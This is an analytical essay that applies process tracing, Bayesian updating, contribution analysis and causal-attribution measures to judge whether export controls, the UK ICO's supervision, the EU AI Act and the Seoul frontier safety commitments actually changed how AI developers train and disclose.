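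In November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. The new US rule on rented chips had taken effect only four days earlier, which is far too little time to design and train a model. An earlier chip shortage could have encouraged the more efficient design, as could the wish to sell a cheaper model.

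### How much of the claim survives

The controls almost certainly changed how DeepSeek divided V3's training among its chips. DeepSeek's engineers link the choice to a specific limit that Nvidia imposed to comply with US rules, and no rival explanation accounts for it as well. The shortage probably also gave the company more reason to write fast communication code. These are real changes in training practice, but they support a much narrower claim than that export controls made Chinese AI efficient.

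Supporters can reasonably argue that scarcity made DeepSeek adopt general methods sooner or develop them further. The company had fewer chips than its network could hold, and it used 8-bit training at a larger scale than had been used for any earlier open model. Sceptics can reply that the same shortage may have held back DeepSeek's models even while it improved the company's methods. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the chip embargo the company's main constraint. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times.

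The evidence that export controls changed training practice across the sector is weak. It consists largely of one company's account, an unnamed researcher's comparison and a rise in efficiency that was already under way. Some Chinese developers may have adopted efficient methods months or even years earlier because of the controls, but current data don't allow a reliable estimate of how much earlier. The data also don't support crediting the controls with the general move to mixture-of-experts models or low-precision training.

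The November 2026 rule allows a better test, because it affects developers that rent chips abroad more than those with enough chips in China. Researchers could record both groups' training methods now, then check whether the renters adopt efficient methods faster than the others over the next year or two. They would need to leave out models already in training when the rule took effect, and measure computing used per unit of performance as well as parameter counts. If the renters only release fewer or smaller models, the rule will have restricted their computing without making their training more efficient.

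## Evidence from inside companies and regulators

The best evidence that export controls changed DeepSeek's training came from its own engineers, who linked one design choice to a specific limit on their chips. Political scientists call this kind of reasoning *process tracing*. It tests a causal claim about one case by working out how the change would have happened under each rival explanation, then looking for evidence of each in documents, dates and people's accounts.

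Suppose a developer starts filtering personal data out of its training set three months after a letter from a privacy regulator. The regulator credits the letter. But the developer had also been sued that year, and a new tool had made filtering much cheaper.

| Possible finding | If the letter caused it | If the lawsuit did | If the cheaper tool did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers started work after the letter arrived | Almost certain | Possible | Possible |
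| The legal department ordered the work | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| The filter removes exactly the kinds of data in the letter | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The filter covers only the regulator's country | Possible | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

A finding helps decide between explanations only if they predict different things. An order from the legal department would count against the cheaper tool as the explanation, but it would not help decide between the letter and the lawsuit. It's best to fill in a table of these predictions before reading the documents, because almost any memo will seem to fit the explanation the reader already prefers.

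### Hoop tests and smoking guns

In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such findings by how much passing a test strengthens an explanation and failing it weakens one. Failing a *hoop test* rules an explanation out. If the engineers started work on the filter before anyone at the company knew about the letter, the letter did not cause it. Evidence that they started afterward doesn't prove much, since they could have had other reasons.

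Passing a *smoking-gun test* strongly supports the explanation, but failing it weakens the explanation only slightly. An internal email telling engineers to build the filter because of the letter would be a smoking gun. Not finding one means little, because people often give such instructions in meetings and companies rarely publish their emails.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and each finding multiplies them:

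**new odds = old odds × (probability of the finding if the claim is true / probability if it is false)**

Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.30 that the letter caused the change, and then finds evidence that is four times as likely if the letter caused it as if it did not. The odds rise from 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43 to about 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71/2.71 ≈ 0.63.

The same starting point shows how the two tests differ. The probabilities in the second and third columns are invented.

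| Test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Probability after passing | Probability after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The numbers are judgements, and sensible people may disagree about them. Writing them down at least shows where they disagree and which conclusions are fragile. If the finding in the first example were only twice as likely under the claim, the result would be 0.46 instead of 0.63.

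A more common mistake is to count the same evidence several times. Multiplying the odds once per finding is valid only if the findings are independent given the explanation. Suppose four news articles report that a regulator changed a company's behaviour, and a researcher treats each as doubling the odds that this is true. A probability of 0.30 then rises to 0.87. If all four articles retell one press release, the odds should double only once, which gives a probability of 0.46.

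### What the UK regulator's ten companies changed

In October 2026, the ICO credited its scrutiny with changes at ten developers. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) and most other reports of the announcement repeat the regulator's wording, including the phrase "made, or committed to make", so they mostly count as a single source.

The regulator set up its supervision programme in 2025. According to Stan, it chose 11 companies by their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. Two of those criteria concern risk, so some improvement through regression to the mean is more plausible than if the regulator had chosen companies purely by size.

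The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh company, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the investigation covers the use of personal data and Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images. The announcement therefore describes only companies that stayed in the cooperative programme. xAI isn't a useful comparison either, because a formal investigation is a stronger intervention than supervision.

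Privacy Laws & Business gives details for only two of the ten companies.

| Company | Change | Status | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Explains in its privacy policy for non-users why it processes personal data at each stage of development | Made | A document |
| Apple | Will describe the purposes of using personal data in training, its safety measures and its exclusion filters | Promised | Documents |
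| Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI | Not described company by company | Made or promised | Unclear |

Apple promised to describe the filters it uses to exclude some data from its training set. Apple will put the description in its privacy documentation and its *legitimate interests assessment*, in which a company weighs its reasons for using personal data without consent against the interests of the people concerned. The filters are part of Apple's training practice, but it may have been using them for years, so the promise may not reflect a change in that practice.

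For all ten together, the ICO lists clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. Clearer information is a change in disclosure. Stronger ways to exercise rights could change training, if a company removes people's data from future training sets when they object, or could just mean a new web form that leads to the same result as the old one. A tougher assessment might lead a company to add safeguards, but the company could also keep its existing ones unchanged.

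The ICO's comments are evidence against a large change in training. It acknowledges that "current foundation model training practices present technical challenges" for complying with UK law, and it has raised the problem with the government. This admission is fairly credible because it makes the programme look less successful. The ICO would have had little reason to make the admission if the ten companies had solved the main problems in how they train models.

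### Comparing the result with the regulator's earlier demands

If the ICO caused the changes, they should resemble what it asked for. According to *Information Commissioner's Office response to the consultation series on generative AI*, the ICO first set out questions for developers in April 2023 and began a five-part consultation in January 2024. It published its conclusions in December 2024. The ICO's accompanying blog post, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), reported a "serious lack of transparency", especially about training data, and called on developers to tell people how they were using their information.

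The conclusions also made it harder to justify *web scraping*, the automated collection of text and images from websites. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *ICO gen AI consultation response*, developers now had to show why other ways of getting data, such as licensing it directly from individuals, would not be suitable. The regulator also revised its position on individual rights, including how developers could build them into their models.

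| What the ICO wanted | What it reported in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell people how their information is used | Clearer information, including Anthropic's updated policy and Apple's promise |
| Show why alternatives to scraping are unsuitable | Apple will update its assessment, with no mention of alternatives |
| Build individual rights into models | Stronger ways to exercise rights, without details |
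| Stop models from reproducing sensitive information | Tougher assessments of safeguards |

*ICO Artificial Intelligence Data Protection Rules & Enforcement*, a page from GDPRLocal, a company that sells compliance services, says the ICO is seeking assurances from 11 developers as part of its supervision programme. The assurances concern how developers protect personal data in training, including controls to stop models repeating it.

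The match is closest on transparency, where companies can comply by rewriting a document, and much looser on demands that might require them to collect different data or train differently. This pattern fits a regulator that influenced what companies publish but had little effect on how they train. However, the ICO may have left out details that companies consider confidential.

Even a close match would be weak evidence for the ICO if another authority had asked for the same things.

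### EU guidance, other regulators and lawsuits

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also adopted an opinion on AI models within a week of the ICO's December 2024 conclusions. In *Mind the gap*, a comparison for the privacy association IAPP, Jameson finds that the British and European guidance broadly aligns. A company that rewrote its privacy policy for the EU could easily have satisfied the British guidance too.

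Jameson also notes differences in practical detail, documentation requirements and the treatment of *special category data*, such as information about health or religion. These differences are the best place to look for evidence, because if a company added something that only the British guidance required, EU guidance probably wasn't the reason.

The countries that a change covers are also informative. Suppose a researcher gives ICO scrutiny a probability of 0.30 as the main cause of one company's change, EU guidance 0.40 and routine revision 0.30. The chance of a change that applies only in the UK might be 0.50 if the ICO caused it and 0.05 under either of the others. If the change turns out to apply only in the UK, the probability that the ICO caused it becomes:

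0.30 × 0.50 / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 0.81

If the change applies worldwide, the same assumptions lower the probability to about 0.18. This result calls for some caution because large companies often prefer one policy for every country. A researcher who thinks the ICO would usually have caused a worldwide change should use a figure above 0.50 for that case. The calculation also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but a company may have responded to both regulators at once.

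Routine revision is a serious alternative explanation. An earlier study of privacy policies found that AI companies tend to change them around product launches. Over the two years, nearly every large developer would have changed its policy at least once even without the ICO's scrutiny. The changes or promised changes by all ten are therefore much weaker evidence of the ICO's influence than they seem.

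Other regulators had acted against some of the same companies. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT led OpenAI to extend its privacy policy in 2023. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and in February South Korea halted new downloads until DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. The ICO is one of several privacy regulators that asked these two companies for similar things.

Lawsuits are a weaker alternative explanation for clearer privacy information. Many lawsuits against AI developers concern copyright, and a company facing one has a reason to say less about its training data. These suits could explain why a company bought books instead of downloading them, but they don't easily explain why Anthropic told non-users more about how it uses their data.

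The date of each change would also help, because it would show whether the change followed the ICO's contact with that company. So would evidence from developers outside the programme. Mistral, for example, has to follow EU guidance but was not among the 11. If its privacy policy gained similar explanations over the same period, EU guidance would look like the more likely cause.

The ICO's scrutiny almost certainly led to Apple's promise, since a company doesn't promise a regulator something unless the regulator is asking. It is less clear whether Apple would have rewritten the documents anyway. For the other changes, the announcement makes some influence on disclosure plausible, but it is not evidence that the sector trains models differently.

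### A change in training during the same period

One of the ten companies, Anthropic, did announce a change in training during the ICO's scrutiny. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let people on consumer plans choose whether the company could use their chats to train models, and the company kept participants' data for five years. The change did not affect business customers. Anthropic said the data would make its models more capable and its safeguards more accurate.

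Anthropic's change gave users a choice, but it also allowed the company to train on more personal data. Regulatory pressure alone is unlikely to have led to that, and Anthropic's stated reasons explain it better. Someone who looked only for changes after the scrutiny began could miss this and credit the ICO with the choice. The ICO may still have affected how Anthropic designed the choice, such as how clearly it explained the setting, but showing that would require drafts or correspondence.

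The ICO has a stronger case from 2024. Its *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) credits the ICO's work with changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and says that some of them stop data processing until the organisations can meet their legal obligations. LinkedIn had been using members' posts to train generative AI in most of the world, though not in the EU. In September 2024, days after this became widely known, LinkedIn suspended training on British members' data while it talked to the ICO.

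EU guidance does not explain why LinkedIn suspended AI training on UK members' data, since LinkedIn had already excluded its EU members. If bad publicity were the cause, we would expect a pause in the US as well, but LinkedIn continued there. This is close to conclusive evidence that the ICO's intervention caused the suspension, and it shows a change in the data used for training rather than in a document. However, only one company paused, in one country, and the ICO describes such pauses as lasting only until companies comply.

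### Contribution analysis

Programme evaluators often use a looser method, *contribution analysis*, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne introduced around 2000. It asks whether a programme was one of the causes of a result, without estimating how large its effect was. The evaluator writes down how the programme should work, step by step, and then collects evidence on each step. Mayne's later versions allow a claim of contribution when four conditions hold:

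1. The explanation of how the programme works is plausible.
2. The programme did what it planned to do.
3. Evidence confirms that the expected steps occurred.
4. The evaluator has accounted for the other main influences on the result.

For the ICO, the expected steps might be that it questions a company, the company's lawyers find gaps, the company rewrites its documents, and its engineers then change how they select training data. The first two conditions hold, the second because the ICO supervised ten of its 11 chosen companies. The evidence for the third covers changes to documents but not to training data. The fourth requires a comparison with EU guidance and routine revision, which the announcement omits.

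The main advantage of writing out all the steps is that it shows where the evidence stops, so people are less likely to treat a new privacy policy as proof of new training methods.

Critics object that the standard is too easy to meet. Large results usually have many causes, so almost any competent programme can claim to have contributed something. *Making Contribution Analysis Work* (Lemire, Nielsen and Dybdal, 2012) argues that the method needs more guidance on testing alternative explanations and proposes a framework for this. Another problem arises when a programme's own staff write the account and choose the evidence, because they know much more about their own meetings than about a rival regulator's.

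Mayne's defence was that a controlled comparison is often impossible and managers still need to know whether their programme is helping. That is reasonable for a regulator deciding whether to continue its supervision. It is less helpful for a government deciding whether supervision is worth its cost, because a finding that supervision contributed is consistent with an effect of any size. Process tracing can strengthen the third and fourth conditions by specifying which findings would count against the programme, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect either.

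### References to the AI Act on Hugging Face

Hugging Face has an unusual amount of written evidence about developers' reasons, because it hosts millions of public models and records edits to them. Each edit, called a *commit*, has a date and usually a short message about what changed. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched these records for references to the EU's AI Act. Their search covered the period up to a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

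They collected about 4.2 million repository cards, which describe a model, dataset or demonstration app, 1.1 million discussion threads and roughly 72 million commits. Their search returned 2,000 cards, 73 discussions and 1,259 commits. Two people read and labeled all of these results, agreed on 96% of the labels, and settled the rest together.

The researchers excluded more than half of the matches (1,764 of 3,332 records), mostly because the search term "AIA" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. That left 1,568 references to the law, or about two for every 100,000 records. An automatic count would have doubled the apparent attention to the law.

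Most references in cards are about compliance or who is responsible for it, often the downstream user. Some cards instead include a claim that the Act does not apply because the model is not general-purpose. In discussions, users mainly report alleged violations.

Commits are the most relevant to whether practice changed, because they record actions. Those that mention the Act mainly update what Mojica-Hanke and colleagues call compliance artifacts, such as compliance checkers, logging mechanisms and datasets for testing whether a model complies. Others edit the parts of a card that concern the Act. So developers mostly cite the Act when they work on compliance tools and documents, which is evidence that it created some new work but not that it changed how they train models.

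The study can't rule out changes in training. It covers only the titles and messages of commits, because the researchers wanted to know how people refer to the law rather than what code it led them to change. None of their six categories is specific to training changes. A developer that removed copyrighted books because of the Act and wrote "clean up data" would not appear in the study. The largest closed models are also missing, since their developers don't publish the weights where the study looked.

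### Reasons and later justifications

Even a commit that names the AI Act doesn't prove that the Act caused the change. Suppose a developer removes pirated books from its training data in March because a publisher has threatened to sue. In August, it edits the model's card to say that it excludes pirated books in accordance with the Act. The statement is true and the exclusion does help the developer comply, but the Act did not cause the removal.

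Citing a law can help a developer even when the law changed nothing. It reassures business customers, and it may help an engineer get approval for work they already wanted to do. The same memo citing the law would exist whether the law secured the approval or only gave managers a respectable argument for a decision they had already made.

The order of events helps to separate practices the Act caused from practices it was later used to justify. On Hugging Face, a researcher could find every card that cites the Act and check whether the practice it describes appeared before or after the citation. If the practice began years earlier, before anyone had proposed the law, the citation is a later justification. If it began only six months earlier, the developer may still have adopted it in anticipation of the law. The edit history lets a researcher date changes to documents and published code,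 but it may not show when a training practice began, because a developer can train a model privately for months and upload everything in a single commit.

Stated reasons also change over time. OpenAI, for example, changed its account of whether the Hugging Face breach had prompted its August 2026 safeguards, so a researcher who used only one of its statements would reach a different conclusion depending on the month it was made.

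### Replies, interviews, court records and assessors

Journalists and researchers often ask companies how they have kept a pledge. MIT Technology Review did this in July 2024, a year after the first White House commitments, and companies cited measures such as adversarial testing and watermarking. The replies are useful for learning what exists, and others can check the specific claims. But they are poor evidence of cause, because the question encourages companies to list everything that fits the pledge, including work they had already begun. Asking what a company had planned and budgeted for before it signed would provide better evidence.

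Interviews with staff can get closer to how a decision was made. An engineer may know that a filter was almost ready when the regulator's letter arrived, while a lawyer may believe that the project began because of the letter. Both see only part of the company, and people tend to remember decisions as more orderly than they were. Interviewers can reduce these problems by speaking to engineers, lawyers and managers separately and asking how a decision was made before mentioning any law. Staff who agree to talk may still differ from those who refuse, and confidentiality agreements can limit what former employees say.

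Court records are often better evidence because they include documents that people wrote at the time, for colleagues. In a copyright suit by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025 quotes internal material indicating that the company had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". It kept its pirated copies but hired someone to find other ways of getting books, and then bought and scanned printed ones. The internal material links this change in how a developer obtained training data to legal risk, but not to any new AI law, and copyright law is far too old to be a recent intervention.

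Court records are also incomplete. Lawyers choose which documents to use, judges quote only what matters to the legal question, and much of the rest stays sealed. The records exist mainly for companies that have been sued, so they overrepresent disputes and contain little about quiet cooperation with regulators.

An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, could observe a decision as it happens, see earlier drafts of a testing plan, and record what staff intended to do before a new rule appeared. That would come closer than any other source here to showing what the company would have done without the rule, though plans can change for many reasons. But an assessor's agreement usually covers safety and may not extend to questions about why the company acts. The company may also be able to remove confidential passages before publication,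 and an assessor who depends on its goodwill for access has a reason to be tactful.

### Who gains from claiming or denying influence

Regulators have to justify their budgets, so they have a reason to claim credit for changes that would have happened anyway. In January 2026 two British ministers also asked the ICO to publish a plan for safe AI-powered innovation by the end of May, according to ICO (2026). That put the ICO under pressure to support growth as well as protect people's data, and an announcement that ten companies had improved without being fined suits both aims.

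The ICO's estimates of who benefits are also generous. On its page about Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, it estimates that 18 million people in the UK use AI and says that they will benefit. Many of them may not use the products that changed.

Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. Open Rights Group's *ICO's failure to enforce is putting the public at risk* reports that the regulator closed complaints about Meta's plans to train on people's posts, saying it had "engaged" with the company but refusing to share details. The group campaigns for tougher enforcement, so it has a reason to portray engagement as weak. Others could judge for themselves if the regulator published the dates and contents of its requests.

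Companies can gain from either crediting a regulator for a change or denying its influence. Crediting the regulator makes a company look cooperative. This is valuable with the ICO, which Poireault reports has promised to keep working with developers that engage constructively and to intervene against those that proceed without adequate safeguards. Denying the regulator's influence lets a company present the change as its own idea and avoid suggesting that its earlier practice was unlawful. A company fighting a law in court may exaggerate how much the law would force it to change.

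Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. If a regulator would claim success in 90% of cases where it had an effect and 60% of cases where it had none, its claim multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises a probability of 0.30 to about 0.39. If a company lobbying against a rule would admit that the rule changed how it trains in 20% of cases where that was true and 2% of cases where it was false, its admission multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the same 0.30 to about 0.81.

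## Dividing credit when several causes would each have been enough

Even complete records may show that a company had two reasons for a change and would have acted on either one. Suppose a developer starts publishing its safety test results when a pledge it has signed and a new state law both call for it. Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the result would have happened but for a given cause. This developer would have published with only the pledge or only the law, so neither passes this *but-for test*, and nothing seems to have caused the change.

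Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when several causes would each have been enough to produce it. If two rules would each have produced a change in training practice, withdrawing one while keeping the other would change nothing, so each rule's effect, measured this way, is zero. Adding the two zeros would wrongly suggest that withdrawing both rules would also change nothing.

### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

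The but-for test asks only whether a cause was necessary. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, also measure whether it was sufficient. They define three quantities, which for AI developers come to this:

- The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the probability of causation under another name: the chance that a developer that the intervention reached, and that adopted the practice, would not have adopted it otherwise.
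- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) concerns developers that the intervention did not reach and that did not adopt the practice. It is the chance that such a developer would have adopted it if the intervention had reached it.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is the chance that a developer picked from the whole sector would adopt the practice with the intervention but not without it.

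As before, data usually give only a range. Write p<sub>1</sub> for the share of developers that adopt the practice with the intervention and p<sub>0</sub> for the share that adopt it without. If chance decides which developers the intervention reaches, then:

**max(0, p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p<sub>1</sub>, 1 − p<sub>0</sub>)**

Dividing both ends by p<sub>1</sub> gives the range for PN, and dividing them by 1 − p<sub>0</sub> gives the range for PS.

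Suppose the law in the example covers nine developers in ten, and either rule always makes a developer publish. With the pledge everyone publishes, and without it 90% do. Both ends of the range for PNS are 0.1, so PN is 10% and PS is 100%. This pledge is always enough to make a developer publish, but it is rarely needed. Suppose instead that nobody would publish without a pledge, and the pledge leads one developer in ten to publish. PNS is again 0.1, but PN is 100% and PS is 10%. Both pledges have an average effect of 10 percentage points, so they can't be distinguished by that figure alone.

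The lower and upper bounds rarely coincide like this. If 60% adopt a practice with a rule and 20% without it, PNS is between 40% and 60%, PN between 67% and 100%, and PS between 50% and 75%. The lower bounds are the exact values if the rule never discourages anyone from adopting the practice. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how knowing some of the causal relationships between factors can narrow these ranges.

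When people choose for themselves, the simple formula can be badly wrong. Tian and Pearl imagine a trial in which 16 of every 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 without it. The trial alone shows only that PN is at least 2/16, or 12.5%. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients choose the drug and two die, while 1,000 refuse it and 28 die. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The deaths among those who refused it account for all 28, so both patients who died after taking it would have lived without it, and PN is 100%. Terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, which hid how dangerous it was for everyone else.

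With pledges, self-selection probably makes the bias run the other way. Nobody has run a trial of AI pledges that could correct for it.

### The NESS test and the Shapley value

Courts have dealt with overdetermination in cases where two fires merged and burnt down a house that either would have destroyed. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test for such cases in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his *NESS test*, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that were actually present. The developer's pledge and staff able to write up the results were together enough for publication. The staff alone would not have been enough, so the pledge was a cause. The law was also a cause, because it was a necessary element of another sufficient set.

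The test counts only conditions that were present at the time. A law passed in September can't have caused a document that appeared the previous February, even if it would have forced the company to write the same document a year later. If the company already expected the law in February, that expectation could have been a cause. The test also gives only a yes or a no, and a minor influence can pass as easily as a major one.

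The *Shapley value* assigns each cause an amount of credit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to causes, it is the average amount each one raises the outcome when the causes are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. If a pledge and a law would each make the same 12 developers publish, whichever comes first adds 12 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets credit for 6.

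This is a sensible way to stop two sponsors from claiming 24 publications between them. But a fair share is not a causal effect, as three different situations show:

| Situation | Publish with pledge only | Publish with law only | Publish with both | Pledge's Shapley share | Fall if the pledge goes and the law stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is enough | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Their effects add up | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
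| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

The pledge gets half the credit in every case, but abandoning it would lose between none and all of the change, depending on the case. A government deciding whether to keep the pledge needs to know how much would be lost, which the last column shows.

The shares also depend on how one counts the causes. If a second state passes a law that would be enough by itself, each of the three causes gets credit for 4 publications, so the pledge loses a third of its credit although nothing about it has changed.

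### Frontier safety frameworks before and after Seoul

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It typically names dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and sets out what the developer will do if a model gets close to having them. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris, "where they have not done so already", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more companies later made the same promise.

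The dates below come mainly from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) and METR's review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025). The scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which rated the text of each framework.

| Date | Company or rule | Event | Score in late 2025 |
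|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First framework | 34% |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First framework | 33% |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | First framework | 20% |
| 21 May 2024 | **Seoul commitments** | 16 companies sign | – |
| 10–11 February 2025 | **Paris summit** | Deadline for frameworks | – |
| February 2025 | Amazon | First framework | 18% |
| February 2025 | Cohere | First framework | 8% |
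| February 2025 | xAI | Draft framework | 16% |
| By March 2025 | G42 | First framework | 24% |
| By March 2025 | Magic | First framework | 11% |
| By March 2025 | Meta | First framework | 21% |
| By March 2025 | Microsoft | First framework | 18% |
| By March 2025 | Naver | First framework | 10% |
| By March 2025 | NVIDIA | First framework | 16% |
| July 2025 | **EU code of practice** | Signatories must write a framework | – |
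| September 2025 | **California's SB 53** | Large developers must publish one from January 2026 | – |
| None by late 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | – | – |

The other two signatories are IBM and Samsung. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, does not count them because IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's document concerns AI that runs on its devices.

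### How many frameworks Seoul could have caused

Twelve of the 20 signatories have a framework, but the Seoul summit can't have caused all twelve, because Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs months earlier. OpenAI (2025) listed its December 2023 framework in an update on its progress under the Seoul commitments. That is fair as a report on compliance, since the commitments accepted existing frameworks, but it would be wrong to count the framework as an effect of the commitments. Scores for the White House commitments have the same problem, since companies could earn points for work that predated them.

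Google DeepMind is a borderline case. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts it among three signatories that already had a detailed policy, but the company published its framework only four days before the summit, when it presumably knew what it would sign. Seoul can therefore have caused at most nine first publications, or ten if Google DeepMind published in anticipation of the summit.

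A stricter count, limited to companies that signed in May 2024 and published a framework afterwards, gives seven. It excludes Magic and NVIDIA, which joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that signatories were added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. A company that joins that late may do so because its framework is ready, in which case the framework led to the signature.

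The lower bound on Seoul's effect is zero, since all nine companies might have published anyway. The earlier trend is one way to narrow the range. After Anthropic's framework, two more appeared in the eight months before the summit. At that pace, two or three companies would have followed by March 2025, but nine did. The total was still twelve in December 2025. Gradual copying between companies is a poor explanation for a burst before a deadline followed by nine months with no new frameworks. But three frameworks are too few to establish a reliable trend, and the growth may have stopped because every willing company had already published.

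Suppose, then, that three of the nine would have published without Seoul. Seventeen signatories had no framework before the summit, so p<sub>1</sub> is 9/17 and p<sub>0</sub> is 3/17. Treating the 17 as typical of similar companies gives these ranges:

- PNS is between 6/17 and 9/17, or 35% to 53%.
- PN is between 6/9 and 9/9, or 67% to 100%.
- PS is between 6/14 and 9/14, or 43% to 64%.

If six would have published anyway, the lower end for PN falls to 33%. The evidence about sufficiency is firmer. Eight of the 17 signed but did not publish the kind of framework they had promised, so signing was clearly not enough.

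Companies that never signed provide little evidence of what signatories would have done without Seoul. Stelling and colleagues name two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and neither had published. Nine of 17 signatories had, which suggests that no company would have published without Seoul. But the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had not published either, so a comparison among Chinese companies alone shows no effect. There is no similar comparison for the companies that did publish.

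### Imitation, EU law and the deadline

The strongest alternative to Seoul as an explanation is that companies imitated the early frameworks. METR, which has promoted the idea since 2023, helped Anthropic develop the first one. An OpenAI executive welcomed the Seoul commitments as a step towards "broader implementation" of practices like the company's own framework. The pledge therefore spread an existing practice. METR found that the nine later frameworks share many elements with the first three, but this doesn't favour either explanation, because a company that followed the Seoul text and one that copied OpenAI would have produced similar documents.

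For some companies, imitation and the Seoul summit may each have been enough. Suppose imitation alone would have led three of the nine to publish, and Seoul alone would have led all nine. Given that imitation was already at work, Seoul added 6 publications. Its Shapley share is 7.5, the average of the 9 it adds if counted first and the 6 it adds if counted second. Its sponsors could point out that it was sufficient for all 9. All three numbers are correct, but only the 6 counts the publications that would not have happened without the summit.

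EU law is a weaker rival explanation for the early publications. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that by January 2025, a draft of the EU's code already called for developers to have a "Safety and Security Framework". A company writing a framework that winter could have been preparing for both the code and the Seoul commitments. But the draft called for companies to make the document available to the AI Office, whereas the Seoul commitments called for them to publish it. EU law can therefore explain why a company wrote a framework better than why it published one. It is also a less natural explanation for Naver, a South Korean company whose government co-hosted the Seoul summit.

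At least three first frameworks date from the month of the Paris deadline. As with the EU's training-data summaries, this clustering is better evidence of the deadline's effect on timing than of whether companies would have published without it. xAI's draft is dated 20 February, nine days after the summit ended. A late draft suggests the company was trying to meet an obligation, and the Seoul commitment is the only one in the table that fell due that month. xAI's final version followed in August 2025, when signatories of the EU code had to start complying, so EU law may explain its timing better than the Seoul commitment does.

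Taken together, the evidence suggests that Seoul caused several of the nine first publications and quite possibly most of them.

### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework changes what a company discloses but may commit it to very little. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A framework combining the best passage from any company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

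The three frameworks from before Seoul scored 29% on average, and the nine later ones, which Seoul could have caused, averaged 16%. The later frameworks mostly scored lower, though G42's and Meta's scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's. G42 had help from SaferAI, the organisation that did the scoring. Anthropic and OpenAI had more time to revise their frameworks and more experience of testing powerful models, so the gap is not an effect of Seoul.

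Companies that signed the pledge also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. In METR's March 2025 review, all three early frameworks included conditions for halting development, but only four of the nine later ones did. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories had failed to meet every part of the pledge. Its examples included Meta and xAI, both listed in the table as having published frameworks. The Seoul pledge may have led companies to publish these frameworks without having much influence on their content.

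None of these scores measures training practice. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, write that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI did not follow its own in one case. It had committed to sharing evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

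Later revisions need a separate explanation. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final version a month later no longer included them. Google DeepMind's third version lets the company justify a release by showing that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. By July, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed such commitments.

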